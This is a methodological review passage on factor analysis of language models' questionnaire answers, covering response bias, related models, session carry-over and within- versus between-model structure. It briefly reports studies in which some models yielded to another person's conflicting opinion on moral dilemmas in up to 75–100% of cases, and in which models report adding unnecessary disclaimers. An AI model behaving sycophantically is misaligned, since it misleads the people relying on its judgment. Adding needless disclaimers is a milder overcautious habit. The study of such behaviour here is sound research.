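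The 47.1% is for questionnaire scores. The share would be smaller for single items, because taking one score from each questionnaire discards its other dimensions.

To interpret the component, Plisiecki and colleagues correlated the models' ratings of each item with their positions on the component. Three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis then rated 300 items on six properties, and 289 of these items could be matched with a correlation. In a regression that included all six properties, two predicted these correlations. Models high on the component gave higher ratings to items about inner life, such as feelings and sensations (standardised coefficient 0.23), and lower ratings to socially desirable items (−0.41). The researchers read the component as partly a readiness to attribute experience to oneself and partly socially desirable responding. They add that endorsing items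 about inner life does not establish that a model has the experiences described.

Together the six properties explained 22.1% of the variation in the item correlations. Most of what makes an item belong to the component is therefore unexplained, though some of the remaining variation is noise.

The direction of one questionnaire's answer scale may hide part of the pattern. Seven of the ten items with the strongest negative correlations come from the BIS/BAS scales, which measure sensitivity to punishment and reward. One is "I feel worried when I think I have done poorly at something important." Answers usually run from 1 for "very true for me" to 4 for "very false for me". If the study kept that order, the negative correlations mean that models high on the component agreed with these statements, just as they agreed that their emotions feel overwhelming when they are upset. The link with inner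 life would then be stronger than the reported coefficient, but a general tendency to agree could also explain these answers.

When a second prompt asked the models to answer as a typical human, the variance between them fell by about 61%. The items on which disagreement fell most included ones about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy, but also persistence and appearance. A score built from the items on which disagreement fell correlated at 0.86 with the component, although both use the same neutral answers. Models evidently differ less in how they picture people than in how they answer for themselves. However, asking for a typical answer would make answers more uniform on any subject.

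### Four traits that merge into one

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) tested the largest panel, 244 models from 49 families, in *Personality Without Persons?*. They first compared five Big Five questionnaires for content validity, the degree to which the items suit what they are meant to measure. The original items, written for people, fell short, but items adapted to language models could reach a sufficient level. The researchers then gave the best questionnaire to the whole panel.

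Four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. Comparisons between base models and their instruction-tuned versions suggested that tuning moves scores toward the socially desirable end. If a panel contains both kinds, tuning shifts several traits at once in some models but not others, which alone makes the traits correlate.

Only 3% of the variance in scores lay between models, which Zierahn and colleagues take as evidence that the questionnaire captures no meaningful differences. The strength of that evidence depends on what the total variance includes. If it is the variance of single answers, and the rest is independent noise, the average of 50 answers would have a reliability of 50 × 0.03 / (1 + 49 × 0.03) = 0.61. A model's identity would then predict little about any one of its answers, but long questionnaires could still rank models with moderate consistency.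 If part of the rest comes from items that every model rates high or low, that part does not affect the comparison between models. The merging of the traits is a more serious problem, because models would rank in nearly the same order on four traits that should be distinct.

### Differences tied to particular words

Kriegmair and Wulff found differences between models that a common response bias cannot explain. Ten open-weight models rated about 107,000 words on 14 properties, such as how concrete, moral or masculine a word is. Each model normally rated a word five times per property at temperature 1, which gave 74.9 million ratings. The rating of word i by model j on repetition k is

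y_ijk = μ + τ_i + β_j + ι_ij + ε_ijk

where μ is the overall mean. The other terms are the part that all models share (τ_i), the model's general tendency (β_j), its stable deviation on that word (ι_ij) and the remainder that changes between repetitions (ε_ijk).

On average, the shared part accounted for 32.1% of the variance and the word-specific deviations for 16.9%. The models' general tendencies and noise made up the rest. The word-specific share ranged from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for its association with men or women. In data simulated without any such deviations, the estimate of this share stayed below 0.033%.

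Each model's deviations also formed a pattern across properties. Kriegmair and Wulff predicted a model's deviations on one property from deviations on the other 13, and the model's own deviations explained on average 1.7 to 3.4 times as much variance as those of other models. All repetitions for a property used the same prompt, so part of a deviation may be a reaction to that prompt's wording. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because each property had its own prompt and the pattern held across properties.

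This result is compatible with that of Meyer and colleagues, although one was interpreted as individuality and the other as an artifact. In the equation for questionnaires, a model's stable leaning on one item is part of the noise e_ij, because only a leaning shared by all of a trait's items counts as the trait. Models can thus differ in thousands of specific judgments without differing much in extraversion. A factor analysis would miss most such differences because it detects what many items share.

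### Separating the explanations

The three studies of human traits leave open several explanations for the dominant dimension: a preference for high or low numbers, a tendency to agree, socially desirable responding, and a readiness to attribute experience to oneself. The test with forward and reverse items cannot separate all of them. For example, a model that rejects every statement about inner life will give low numbers both to "Get stressed out easily" and to "Am relaxed most of the time". Both of its averages are therefore low, and the equation counts this as response bias even though the content of the items caused it.

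Four IPIP items illustrate which answers would distinguish the explanations. The table gives the predicted answers for a model with only one tendency.

| Item | Prefers high numbers | Agrees with anything | Gives desirable answers | Attributes experience to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Am relaxed most of the time | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| Get stressed out easily | Agrees | Agrees | Disagrees | Agrees |
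| Pay attention to details | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | No prediction |
| Insult people | Agrees | Agrees | Disagrees | No prediction |
| Any of these, if 1 means "agree" | Disagrees | As above | As above | As above |

A questionnaire would need many items of each kind, with the scale reversed for half of the items within each kind. Meyer and colleagues point out that nobody has tried reversing only half the items in this way. They reversed the scale for whole questionnaires, which changes the direction of a preference for high numbers in every item at once and so leaves that preference mixed with the trait.

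The evidence supports more than one explanation. A preference for certain numbers or labels is the most plausible explanation for the lottery results, because those tasks do not ask about feelings or invite flattering answers. It also fits the five models that gave the same number to all 300 items. But the biases were more consistent within one type of instrument than between questionnaires and tasks, so they do not seem to be a single fixed bias in each model. The differences between models also shrank greatly when the models were told to answer as a typical human, whereas a pure preference for certain numbers should have persisted.

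Social desirability should show up in the forward-reverse test as trait variance, since it raises agreeableness and lowers neuroticism. That variance was at most a fifth of the total in the panel of Meyer and colleagues, yet desirability was the strongest property in the regression by Plisiecki and colleagues. The discrepancy may come from the panels, since the first consists mostly of open-weight models, some with only a billion parameters, and the second has many large commercial models. If bias toward certain numbers is weaker in more capable models, other tendencies such as desirability will account for a larger share of the variance. Running both analyses on the same panel would test this.

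The Gavagai scale, one of the 45 questionnaires, could help show with little extra work how much of the dominant component is a general response tendency. It consists of eight nonsense statements, which describe no experience or desirable trait that a model could endorse. If the models' scores on it correlate strongly with their scores on the dominant component, a general response tendency must be a large part of that component.

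### Related models

Every panel of models includes related models, whereas surveys of people normally avoid recruiting whole families. Plisiecki and colleagues used 50 models, 19 of them from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The ten models in the word-rating study include two from the Qwen3 series and two from OpenAI's gpt-oss series. Meyer and colleagues count different sizes of the same model as separate respondents because each is trained separately. But such models usually share training data and methods, so they are not independent.

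Relatedness among models can create a factor by itself. Suppose 5 of 25 models belong to one family and answer ten otherwise unrelated items one point higher than the other models do. This difference adds a covariance of 0.2 × 0.8 × 1² = 0.16 to every pair of these items. If each item has a variance of 0.30 from other sources, every pair correlates at 0.16/0.46 = 0.35, and a factor analysis finds a common factor with loadings of 0.59. The factor reflects family membership, but a researcher would probably name it after some theme in the ten items.

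*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* tested whether its factors depended on any one developer's models by refitting them 17 times, leaving out a different developer each time. It compared the loadings using Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is 1 when loadings are proportional. Factors are conventionally considered equivalent at 0.95 or above. Most factors stayed similar whichever developer was left out. The exception was the factor labelled Verbosity, whose congruence fell to 0.61 without OpenAI's four models.

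This is probably because GPT-5.4 Nano scored 3.72 standard deviations below the average on Verbosity. The squared standardised scores of the 25 models add up to about 24, and this model contributes 3.72² = 13.8, or 58% of the variance. The factor therefore mostly separates one model from the other 24. A researcher can spot such a case by plotting the factor scores, without refitting anything.

Models from the same developer can differ. On the dominant component of Plisiecki and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, in a panel whose highest score was 8.05. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro were similarly far apart. Counting each developer as one respondent would throw away these real differences. The table shows how uncertain a correlation of zero would be under the two extreme assumptions.

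| Panel | Models | Families or developers | Standard error if all models are independent | Standard error if each group counts once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zierahn and colleagues | 244 | 49 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Plisiecki and colleagues | 50 | 16 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* | 25 | 17 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Some results hold even under the pessimistic assumption. The smallest forward-reverse correlation among the models, +0.61 for agreeableness, has a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.75 if the 56 models are independent. If they were equivalent to only 25 independent models, the interval would be 0.28 to 0.81, still far from the −0.69 found in people. The pattern of loadings on dozens of items is much less reliable, because it depends on hundreds of correlations, each with an error of this size.

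### Fewer models than items

Twenty-five models can differ from one another along at most 24 independent dimensions, however many items they answer. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* used 240 items from 25 models in its factor analysis. A comparison with random data suggested 19 factors, but the study kept five after comparing solutions with five to nine. A factor model in which each item loads only on its own factor had a comparative fit index of 0.53, and one that allowed other loadings had 0.65, both below the usual threshold of 0.95. The five factors were almost identical in two separate halves of the runs, but both halves came from the same 25 models.

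Missing answers make the problem worse. Plisiecki and colleagues estimated the loadings for each questionnaire only from models that had answered all of its items. For 16 of the 45 questionnaires, these models did not outnumber the items, and they used principal components instead of factor analysis. Only nine models had complete answers to a 39-item anxiety questionnaire. Only two had complete answers to a questionnaire about coping with stress, and a single dimension always fits two models' answers perfectly. The 48 models without a coping score received a zero, so that questionnaire contributed almost nothing usable to the overall component.

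Adding models is harder than adding people because the number of independently developed models is limited. The 244-model panel is about ten times the size of the 25-model panel, but it has only about three times as many model families as the smaller panel has developers.

### One answer per model

If each model answers an item once, its answer combines a stable tendency with random variation from sampling. Plisiecki and colleagues could check the size of this variation because three items appeared twice with identical prompts. The two answers matched in 70.5% of the pairs and correlated at 0.55. If 0.55 is the typical reliability of a single answer, the random variation nearly halves the observed correlations between items.

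The researchers sent each item in a separate call, so sampling noise can only weaken factors, and they kept temperature 1 as a conservative choice. The noise also shrinks when a score adds up many items. For 35 items that appeared in two questionnaires, the models' average answers correlated at 0.915 between the two. The dominant component is therefore better supported than the loadings of single items within a questionnaire.

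Temperature 0 removes the random draw but introduces a different error. Suppose one model gives the answer 4 a probability of 0.52 and the answer 2 a probability of 0.48, and a second model reverses these probabilities. Their expected answers are nearly the same, 3.04 and 2.96, but at temperature 0 the first always answers 4 and the second always answers 2. Repeating the calls would not reveal the problem, because each model would give the same answer again. At temperature 0, a model with a slight preference for one number can also give that number for every item, which may have exaggerated the bias of some models in the panel of Meyer and colleagues. Their results from versions of the procedure that use the scores of all options suggest that this effect did not create the overall pattern.

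Kriegmair and Wulff found that the average of five sampled ratings agreed better with human ratings than the single rating at temperature 0 did, for all ten models and all 14 properties, although the average gain in correlation was only 0.03. The repeated ratings also let them separate a model's stable deviation on a word (ι_ij) from noise (ε_ijk), which one rating per word would not have allowed. Similarly, one answer per questionnaire item is not enough to separate a model's stable deviation on that item from noise.

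### From the panel to a single model

A panel with hundreds of unrelated models, many answers from each and balanced items would avoid these defects, and its factors would describe precisely how models differ from one another. They would still not describe how one model's answers vary together, because they would come from the between-model covariance matrix, and the within-model matrix can have any other pattern.

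*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* reports alphas between 0.93 and 0.97 for its five scales across 25 models. The study also computed alpha for each scale within each model, over that model's 30 runs. Of these 125 values, 122 scatter around zero, between −0.86 and 0.49. The other three are 1.00, probably because most of the items hardly varied in those models. Models that rate themselves high on one item of a scale reliably rate themselves high on the others, but when a model answers one item higher than usual in a run, it is no more likely to answer the rest higher in that run.

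The study sent each item in a separate call, which made the answers within each model statistically independent. This design guaranteed within-model alphas near zero, so they are not evidence that the models lack internal structure. A scale can still be almost perfectly consistent between models under these conditions, so between-model consistency carries no information about consistency within a model. Asking all items in one session would produce correlations within a model, but these would include carry-over from earlier answers.

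On the Verbosity scale, models that report adding unnecessary disclaimers also tend to report closing with an offer to say more. This doesn't show that training one model to drop the disclaimers would also remove the closing offers, because some models' training may have produced both habits without either depending on the other. To find out, a developer has to change the model and measure both habits before and after.

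## Estimating both levels in one study

A table with one row per respondent contains only the sum of the between and within covariances, so estimating both levels requires repeated answers from every respondent. The most useful arrangement is a crossed design, in which every model answers as every persona and each combination answers several times. Kriegmair and Wulff used the same arrangement for their word ratings, because a model's particular reaction to a word can be identified only if other models rated that word too.

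### Collecting the answers

The following sizes would suit a 50-item questionnaire. With fixed settings, each combination of model and persona is one configuration.

| Part of the study | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 10 models answer as 200 personas, in 10 whole-questionnaire sessions each | 20,000 sessions | Estimate the covariances at both levels |
| The same 2,000 configurations answer each item twice, in separate calls | 200,000 calls | Measure answers that earlier items cannot influence |
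| Each model answers without a persona in 400 sessions | 4,000 sessions | Estimate the within structure of one configuration |

Ten models are enough for a rough estimate of how much models differ, but not for a factor analysis of the differences, because ten models can differ along at most nine dimensions. A researcher interested mainly in models would use more models and fewer personas. If a provider returns token probabilities, one separate call per item is enough, since it gives the whole distribution of answers.

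The questionnaire should have as many reverse-keyed as forward-keyed items, so that the researcher can run the forward-reverse test at both levels. Every session needs its own random item order, which the script stores with the answers. The temperature stays fixed, and the script sends the sessions of all configurations in random order, so that a silent model update does not affect only one group of personas. The researcher also has to choose a reasoning setting. Kriegmair and Wulff switched reasoning off in the Qwen3 models and set it to low in OpenAI's gpt-oss models. A researcher who leaves it on should store the reasoning text, because it is part of the context that the answers in a session share.

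Lin advises researchers to fix the unit of analysis and a stopping rule before collecting data. More rows are easy to generate, and a researcher who keeps adding sessions until a factor looks clean will eventually get that result.

### Splitting the variance

The first analysis takes one item or scale score at a time and splits its variance:

y_mpr = μ + M_m + P_p + I_mp + e_mpr

Here y_mpr is the answer of model m as persona p in session r, and μ is the overall mean. M_m is the model's general tendency, P_p is the part of a persona's answer that all models share, I_mp is the part specific to one model playing one persona, and e_mpr changes from session to session. This is Kriegmair and Wulff's equation with personas in place of words.

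The variance of averages overstates the real differences, because an average of a few sessions still contains noise. Suppose one model answers as 200 personas in 10 sessions each. The 200 averages have a variance of 0.30, and answers from the same persona have a variance of 1.0 between sessions. An average of 10 independent sessions keeps a tenth of that variance, so

variance between personas = 0.30 − 1.0/10 = 0.20

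Without the correction, the researcher would overstate the variance between personas by 50%. The crossed design extends the calculation to all ten models. These numbers are invented but are consistent with the ones above.

| Averages | Observed variance | Noise to subtract | Corrected variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One persona in one model, after removing that model's and that persona's general levels | 0.180 | 1.0/10 = 0.100 | 0.08 |
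| One persona, over 10 models | 0.138 | 0.08/10 + 1.0/100 = 0.018 | 0.12 |
| One model, over 200 personas | 0.051 | 0.08/200 + 1.0/2,000 ≈ 0.001 | 0.05 |

The variance of 0.20 between personas in a single model thus consists of 0.12 that all models share and 0.08 that depends on which model plays the persona. If the model-specific part were much larger than the shared part, a factor analysis of one model's personas would mostly describe that model.

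The estimate of the variance between models is the least precise, because it is based on only ten models. If the models' tendencies are normally distributed, an estimated variance of 0.051 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.024 to 0.17. The estimated variance between the 200 personas has a standard error of only about 10% of its value.

Subtraction can also produce a negative estimate when the real variance is close to zero. To check whether an estimate is larger than noise alone would produce, a researcher can simulate data sets from the fitted model without the interaction term and fit the full model to each. Kriegmair and Wulff did this with 100 simulated data sets for each property.

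Covariances need the same correction. If S_means is the covariance matrix of the unit averages, S_within is the average covariance matrix of the items across sessions of the same unit, and n is the number of sessions per unit, then

between covariance matrix = S_means − S_within / n

When the items come from separate calls, the off-diagonal entries of S_within have an expected value of zero, so the correction shrinks only the variances. When the items share a session, the correction also changes the covariances.

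### Shuffling answers inside each configuration

Shuffling the answers shows how much of a pooled factor solution comes from covariance between items within configurations. Within each configuration, the researcher randomly reassigns each item's ten answers to the ten sessions, separately for each item. Every item keeps the same mean and variance in each configuration, but the answers in a row no longer come from the same session, so the expected covariance between items within configurations is zero. If a factor analysis of the shuffled table still gives the same factors, they come from differences between configurations.

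Suppose one model answers two items as 200 personas, in 10 sessions per persona. Each item has the variances from the example, 0.20 between personas and 1.0 within them. The covariance of the two items is 0.12 between personas and 0.40 within them.

| Analysis | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 sessions as collected | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| All 2,000 sessions after shuffling | 0.16 | 0.13 |
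| Averages of the personas | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Averages of the personas, corrected | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Sessions within a persona | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The pooled correlation of 0.43 is close to the within-persona correlation, and shuffling lowers it to 0.13. That is still slightly too high, because averages over ten sessions contain a tenth of the within-persona covariance, or 0.04. To remove this contribution, the researcher can average one item over sessions 1 to 5 and the other over sessions 6 to 10, then correlate the averages across personas. The two averages share no session, so their expected covariance is 0.12.

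Repeating the shuffle gives a significance test. The researcher subtracts each configuration's averages, computes the variance the first component explains in the remaining data, and compares it with the same figure from 1,000 shuffled tables. If the real figure is larger than 950 of the shuffled figures, answers in the same session depend on each other.

The separate-call controls should not give a significant result on this test, because separate calls with a fixed configuration have no covariance for shuffling to remove. If shuffling weakens their correlations, something that should have stayed the same, such as the model version or the temperature, changed between rows.

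### Fitting a factor model at each level

The shuffle shows on which level the covariance lies, but not whether the two levels have the same factors. For that, the researcher fits a two-level factor model, which gives each level its own loadings:

x_cr = τ + Λ_B η_c + u_c + Λ_W ζ_cr + e_cr

The vector x_cr contains the answers of configuration c in session r, and τ contains the items' overall means. η_c contains the configuration's stable factor levels and ζ_cr the factor levels that vary by session. The loadings are Λ_B between configurations and Λ_W within them. The remainder u_c is a stable leaning on single items, and e_cr is noise. With Φ for factor covariances and Θ for the variances of the remainders, the model implies two covariance matrices:

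Σ_between = Λ_B Φ_B Λ_B′ + Θ_B

Σ_within = Λ_W Φ_W Λ_W′ + Θ_W

Perfect measurement invariance would make Λ_B and Λ_W equal and Θ_B zero. A large Θ_B means that configurations differ in their responses to particular items in ways the factors do not explain, as the models in the word-rating study did with particular words.

Standard two-level software handles one kind of grouping, but the crossed design groups sessions by both persona and language model. The simplest solution is to fit the two-level model separately for each of the ten language models, with personas as the grouping units. Each fit uses 200 personas and 2,000 sessions. Comparing the ten fits also shows whether the between-persona loadings replicate across language models.

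A single Λ_W describes the average persona and can hide opposite structures, as in studies of people. Ten sessions are far too few to estimate one persona's own structure. The 400 sessions per model without a persona allow at least one comparison, because a correlation of zero has a standard error of 0.05 with 400 sessions.

Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is 1 for proportional loadings, then compares a factor's loadings at the two levels. If b_i is the loading of item i between configurations and w_i its loading within them, the coefficient is

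φ = Σ b_i w_i / √(Σ b_i² × Σ w_i²)

In the example below, the loadings are invented and all four items measure extraversion.

| Item | Between | Within, shared trait | Within, same number repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Am the life of the party | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| Don't talk a lot | −0.7 | −0.35 | 0.4 |
| Feel comfortable around people | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.4 |
| Keep in the background | −0.8 | −0.40 | 0.4 |
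| Congruence with the between loadings | | 1.00 | −0.03 |

The shared trait varies less within configurations than between them, which halves the loadings but leaves the congruence at 1. If the model instead tends to repeat a number during a session, all four items load in the same direction and the congruence disappears.

A high congruence coefficient can mislead when all loadings are positive. Loadings of 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 have a congruence of 0.86 with four loadings of 0.5, although the first factor depends almost entirely on two items. Balanced keys reduce this problem if the researcher examines the loadings both before and after recoding the reverse-keyed items. Rotating one solution towards the other also raises the coefficient. The researcher can estimate the coefficient's uncertainty by resampling personas with replacement, keeping all sessions of each drawn persona together,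 and repeating the whole analysis several hundred times.

Comparing loadings makes sense only if the same items belong together at both levels. When Zhang and Ma compared digital twins with people, they first checked whether the items formed the same groups, then tested the loadings by randomly reassigning the labels "twin" and "human" to see how large a difference chance would produce. Their loading was the sum of the absolute strengths of an item's links to the other items in its group, so it cannot show whether a link changes sign. The sign matters when comparing levels, as the last column of the example shows.

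### Separating carry-over from stable structure

Within-session factors could instead arise because the model continues from its earlier answers. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, by Kocielnik and colleagues, shows how strong this influence can be. They asked 11 models about their intentions and then gave them a task, in the same session or a separate one. In the sycophancy task, a model answered a moral dilemma, saw somebody else's conflicting opinion and answered again.

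The intention to follow a policy such as independent judgment correlated at 0.47 with matching behaviour in the same session, but at −0.07 in separate sessions. Several models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, almost never gave in to the other opinion when the questionnaire was in their context, but did so 75% to 100% of the time when it was not. The questions named the policy, so their wording may have influenced the models as much as the models' own answers did. In the honesty task, which compares a model's confidence before and after it reviews its answer, the correlation fell only from 0.67 in the same session to 0.53 in separate sessions.

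For a questionnaire, a model of carry-over can be as simple as

x_t = μ_t + ρ (x_(t−1) − μ_(t−1)) + k_t s + e_t

where x_t is the answer in position t and μ_t is that item's expected answer, which the separate-call controls estimate. The coefficient ρ is the carry-over from the previous answer. The session's state s moves forward-keyed items up and reverse-keyed items down, so k_t is +1 or −1. Random item order makes the two influences distinguishable, because the same pair of items is sometimes adjacent and sometimes far apart.

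The researcher can check this by plotting the correlation between two answers' deviations from μ_t against the distance between their positions. Carry-over from the previous answer fades with distance, whereas a state that lasts the whole session adds the same correlation at every distance, positive for items with the same keying and negative for items with opposite keying.

Even a correlation that does not fade can come from carry-over, since a model might follow the average of all its earlier answers. For a stronger test, the script replaces the model's first five answers in some sessions with randomly chosen numbers, as Armstrong inserted a Yes or No. These numbers cannot reflect any disposition of the model. If a high number inserted for "Am the life of the party" lowers the later answer to "Keep in the background", the model is responding to the answers in its context, and at least part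 of the within-session extraversion factor comes from carry-over.

Random order also reduces bias at the between-person level. If every session used the same order, each item would always follow the same neighbour, and carry-over from that neighbour would shift the item's average differently for each persona. More sessions would not remove this shift. With a new order in every session, the effects of particular neighbours largely average out. The remaining influence of the session format appears as a difference between a configuration's session averages and its separate-call averages.

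### The Ergodicity Information Index

The comparisons so far produce many numbers. In *Toward a Psychology of Individuals*, Golino, Nesselroade and Christensen (2025) propose a single number, the Ergodicity Information Index, which measures how much information a researcher loses by describing every individual with the population's structure. That structure is a network in which two items share an edge if they remain associated when the other items are held constant.

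In the code that Golino and Christensen, in *Ergodicity Information Index*, provide for the statistical language R, the default calculation has four steps:

1. Take one network for each individual and one for the population, and record only whether each edge exists.
2. Give each individual a prime number, and label each edge with the product of the primes of everyone who has it. If three individuals have the numbers 2, 3 and 5, an edge found in the first and third gets the label 10. A number has only one factorisation into primes, so 10 identifies exactly who has the edge.
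3. Write the labelled edges as text in random order, compress the text and measure its length. Average the length over 5,000 random orders. Do the same for the population network, in which every edge has the label 2.
4. Combine the two average lengths, K_individuals and K_population, in the formula below.

EII = (√(F + 1))^((K_individuals / K_population) / ln L)

F is the number of factors in the population network, and L is the number of edges that at least one individual has. Repetitive text compresses well, so the file is short when everyone has the same edges and all labels are identical. Differences between people's networks make the labels differ, which lengthens the file and raises the index.

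The index is hard to interpret by itself because it also depends on the number of factors. With 100 edges and a length ratio of 1.2, it is 1.26 for five factors and 1.09 for one. *Bootstrap Test for the Ergodicity Information Index*, in the documentation of the R package EGAnet, describes a test that compares the index with simulated values instead. For each individual, the test keeps the edges that the population network lacks and replaces the shared edges with the same number of edges drawn at random from the population network. If the real index is significantly lower than the simulated values, the population structure is sufficient to describe everyone.

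In any other case, the documentation says to expect a nonergodic process. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because an inconclusive result counts against ergodicity. Short or noisy series could produce such a result even if all individuals shared one structure. Passing the test does not establish ergodicity either, because the test covers edges but not averages. The default setting also ignores the signs of edges, so an item pair with a strong positive link in one individual and an equally strong negative link in another gets the same code in both.

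In simulations, the index distinguished ergodic from nonergodic systems. Golino and colleagues applied it to repeated measurements from personality research and neuroscience and found both data sets nonergodic. When they grouped individuals with similar networks, some groups were ergodic. In the neuroscience data, two groups matched younger and older adults. Hamaker and Schuurman cite this study among those showing that individuals usually differ at least to some extent. The grouping method could be useful for language models, for example to find out whether models from the same developer share a structure.

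Independent sessions are the wrong input for the usual version of the index, though. According to RDocumentation, the package estimates the networks by calculating from a time series how quickly each variable is changing and looking for variables that change together. EGAnet's *Intra- and Inter-individual dynEGA* requires each individual's rows in order of time. Independent sessions have no such order, so a researcher could shuffle them without losing information.

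If the researcher ignores this and uses the five-row window from the package's example, the rate of change is the slope of a line through five consecutive sessions. If the sessions are independent, the slopes of two items have the same expected correlation as the two items have within a session, so the calculation adds no information about change. It also wastes data, because neighbouring windows share four of their five rows. With the windows, 400 sessions estimate a weak correlation only about as precisely as 200 would without them.

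Using slopes also removes the stable differences between personas before the software estimates any network, because adding a constant to a series does not change its slope. The index would therefore compare each configuration's within-session structure with a pooled within-session structure, and would leave out the covariance matrix of the personas' averages.

To use it as intended, a researcher would need respondents with a history, such as agents that keep a memory and answer the same questionnaire every day for several months. Each agent would need a long enough series of answers to estimate its own network. A 50-item questionnaire has 1,225 possible edges, so a much shorter one would be more realistic.

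### Different slopes within and between 11 models

Kocielnik and colleagues examined both levels in one data set, although they studied prediction, not factors. They used the Theory of Planned Behavior, which predicts an action from a person's stated intention to perform that specific action. One task was a text version of the Implicit Association Test, which measures stereotyped associations in six domains. Each model answered under 27 combinations of temperature, seed and system prompt, with two opposite policies for each task, giving 54 observations per model.

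Their regression separates the levels with two predictors:

y_mi = β_0 + β_within (x_mi − x̄_m) + β_between x̄_m + ε_mi

Here x_mi is the intention that model m reports in condition i, x̄_m is the model's average over its conditions, and y_mi is its behaviour. The within slope shows whether a model behaves differently in conditions where it reports more intention than usual. The between slope shows whether models with a higher average intention behave differently from other models. For the typists, the within slope of errors on speed would be positive and the between slope negative.

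For intention and implicit bias, with both variables standardised, the within slope was −0.63 (95% confidence interval −0.79 to −0.47) and the between slope −0.03 (−0.07 to 0.01). Models followed a policy less closely in the conditions where they reported more intention to follow it, while a model's average intention barely predicted its average behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues compare the within result to people who try to suppress a bias and show more of it instead.

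Part of the gap may simply come from the scoring. The behaviour score measures agreement with the policy in the current condition, which is either unbiased categorisation or fast, intuitive responding. Suppose a model always shows the same strong stereotypes and scores 0.3 under the unbiased policy and 0.7 under the intuitive one. If it reports a stronger intention to follow the unbiased policy than the intuitive one, the within slope is negative even though its behaviour never changed. The two scores average 0.5 for any constant level of bias, so the models' averages hardly differ and the between slope must be close to zero.

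Other results in the paper fit this explanation. Implicit bias changed little with the questionnaire. When the researchers used raw bias scores instead, the difference in intention between the two policies had a weak positive correlation (0.16) with the difference in bias. They conclude that the inverse relation must be between the models' baselines, but the between slope of −0.03 does not support that.

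The Big Five results that use raw behaviour avoid the scoring problem, and their between and within slopes still differ. In a card game that measures risk-taking, models with higher average neuroticism took less risk, with a standardised between slope of 0.63 in the expected direction. The within slope was practically zero, and all eight trait–task pairings had within slopes of 0.05 or less in size. Neuroticism scores might help someone choose between models, but a change in one model's score between prompts did not predict a change in its risk-taking.

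With only 11 models, any between slope is imprecise. Conscientiousness had an even larger between slope for honesty, 0.68, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). If the true correlation between two model averages is zero, 95% of samples of 11 models will give a correlation between about −0.60 and 0.60. The interval around −0.03 is therefore surprisingly narrow, probably because the averages are nearly constant. Lin also warns that ordinary cluster-robust standard errors, the kind used here, are unreliable with few clusters and recommends corrected methods or sensitivity analyses.

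In the paper, reliability depended heavily on the source of the rows. The researchers computed Cronbach's alpha for a 44-item Big Five questionnaire within each model, over that model's conditions. For extraversion, the average over the 11 models was 0.24 when the conditions differed in temperature, seed and system prompt, and 0.86 when they differed in persona. Excluding GPT-4o mini, whose answers hardly varied, raised the first average only to 0.63. The questionnaire and the models were the same in both cases, so much of the consistency came from the personas.

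An intraclass correlation needs the same care. For implicit bias with personas, the paper reports 0.98 for how consistently the models can be ranked, but differences between models account for only 4% of the variance. Both numbers can be right if 0.98 refers to each model's average over its 540 observations. The ranking of the 11 averages is very stable, but it is almost impossible to tell from one observation which model produced it.

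### Judging a published factor analysis

A reader can judge most published analyses with a few questions:

1. What is a row, and how many distinct personas, models and prompts produced the rows?
2. Did the items share a session, and did their order change between sessions?
3. Did each respondent answer more than once, and how much of the variance lies within respondents?
4. Did the analysts use single runs, averages or a pooled table of both?
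5. Are half the items reverse-keyed, and do they load in the opposite direction before recoding?
6. Do the factors recur with new personas or models, and not only with new runs of the old ones?
7. Is the conclusion about the level whose covariances the analysts used?

Lin's checklist adds that the article should report the exact prompts, the model version, the dates of the queries, the sampling settings, the raw answers, the number of clusters and their intraclass correlations. A reader who has the raw answers and the configuration of each row can run the shuffle without calling any model. If these are missing, the reader can often still find signs of trouble in the article itself.

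| Failure | Visible sign |
|---|---|
| The rows come from separate calls with one fixed configuration | The factors explain no more variance than factors from random data, and the loadings change from one half of the rows to the other |
| The analysts count rows as respondents | The sample size is in the thousands, but there are only a few dozen personas or models and no intraclass correlation |
| Response bias forms a factor | Forward- and reverse-keyed items load in the same direction before recoding, or form two separate factors |
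| The personas contain the factors | The number of factors matches the number of traits in the persona descriptions |
| Earlier answers influence later ones | Items load together with their neighbours in the questionnaire, and the factors change with a new item order |
| A setting changes from row to row | The first factor separates items by which end of the scale the model favours, and scores on it follow the temperature |
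| One model or family dominates | One factor score is several standard deviations from the rest, or a factor disappears without one developer's models |
| The answers hardly vary | The analysts drop constant items, the software finds no solution, or factors correlate above 1 |
| Alpha stands in for a factor analysis | Every scale has a high alpha, but the article does not report correlations between the scales |
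| The conclusion is about the wrong level | Each respondent has one row, but the article describes what happens inside a model |
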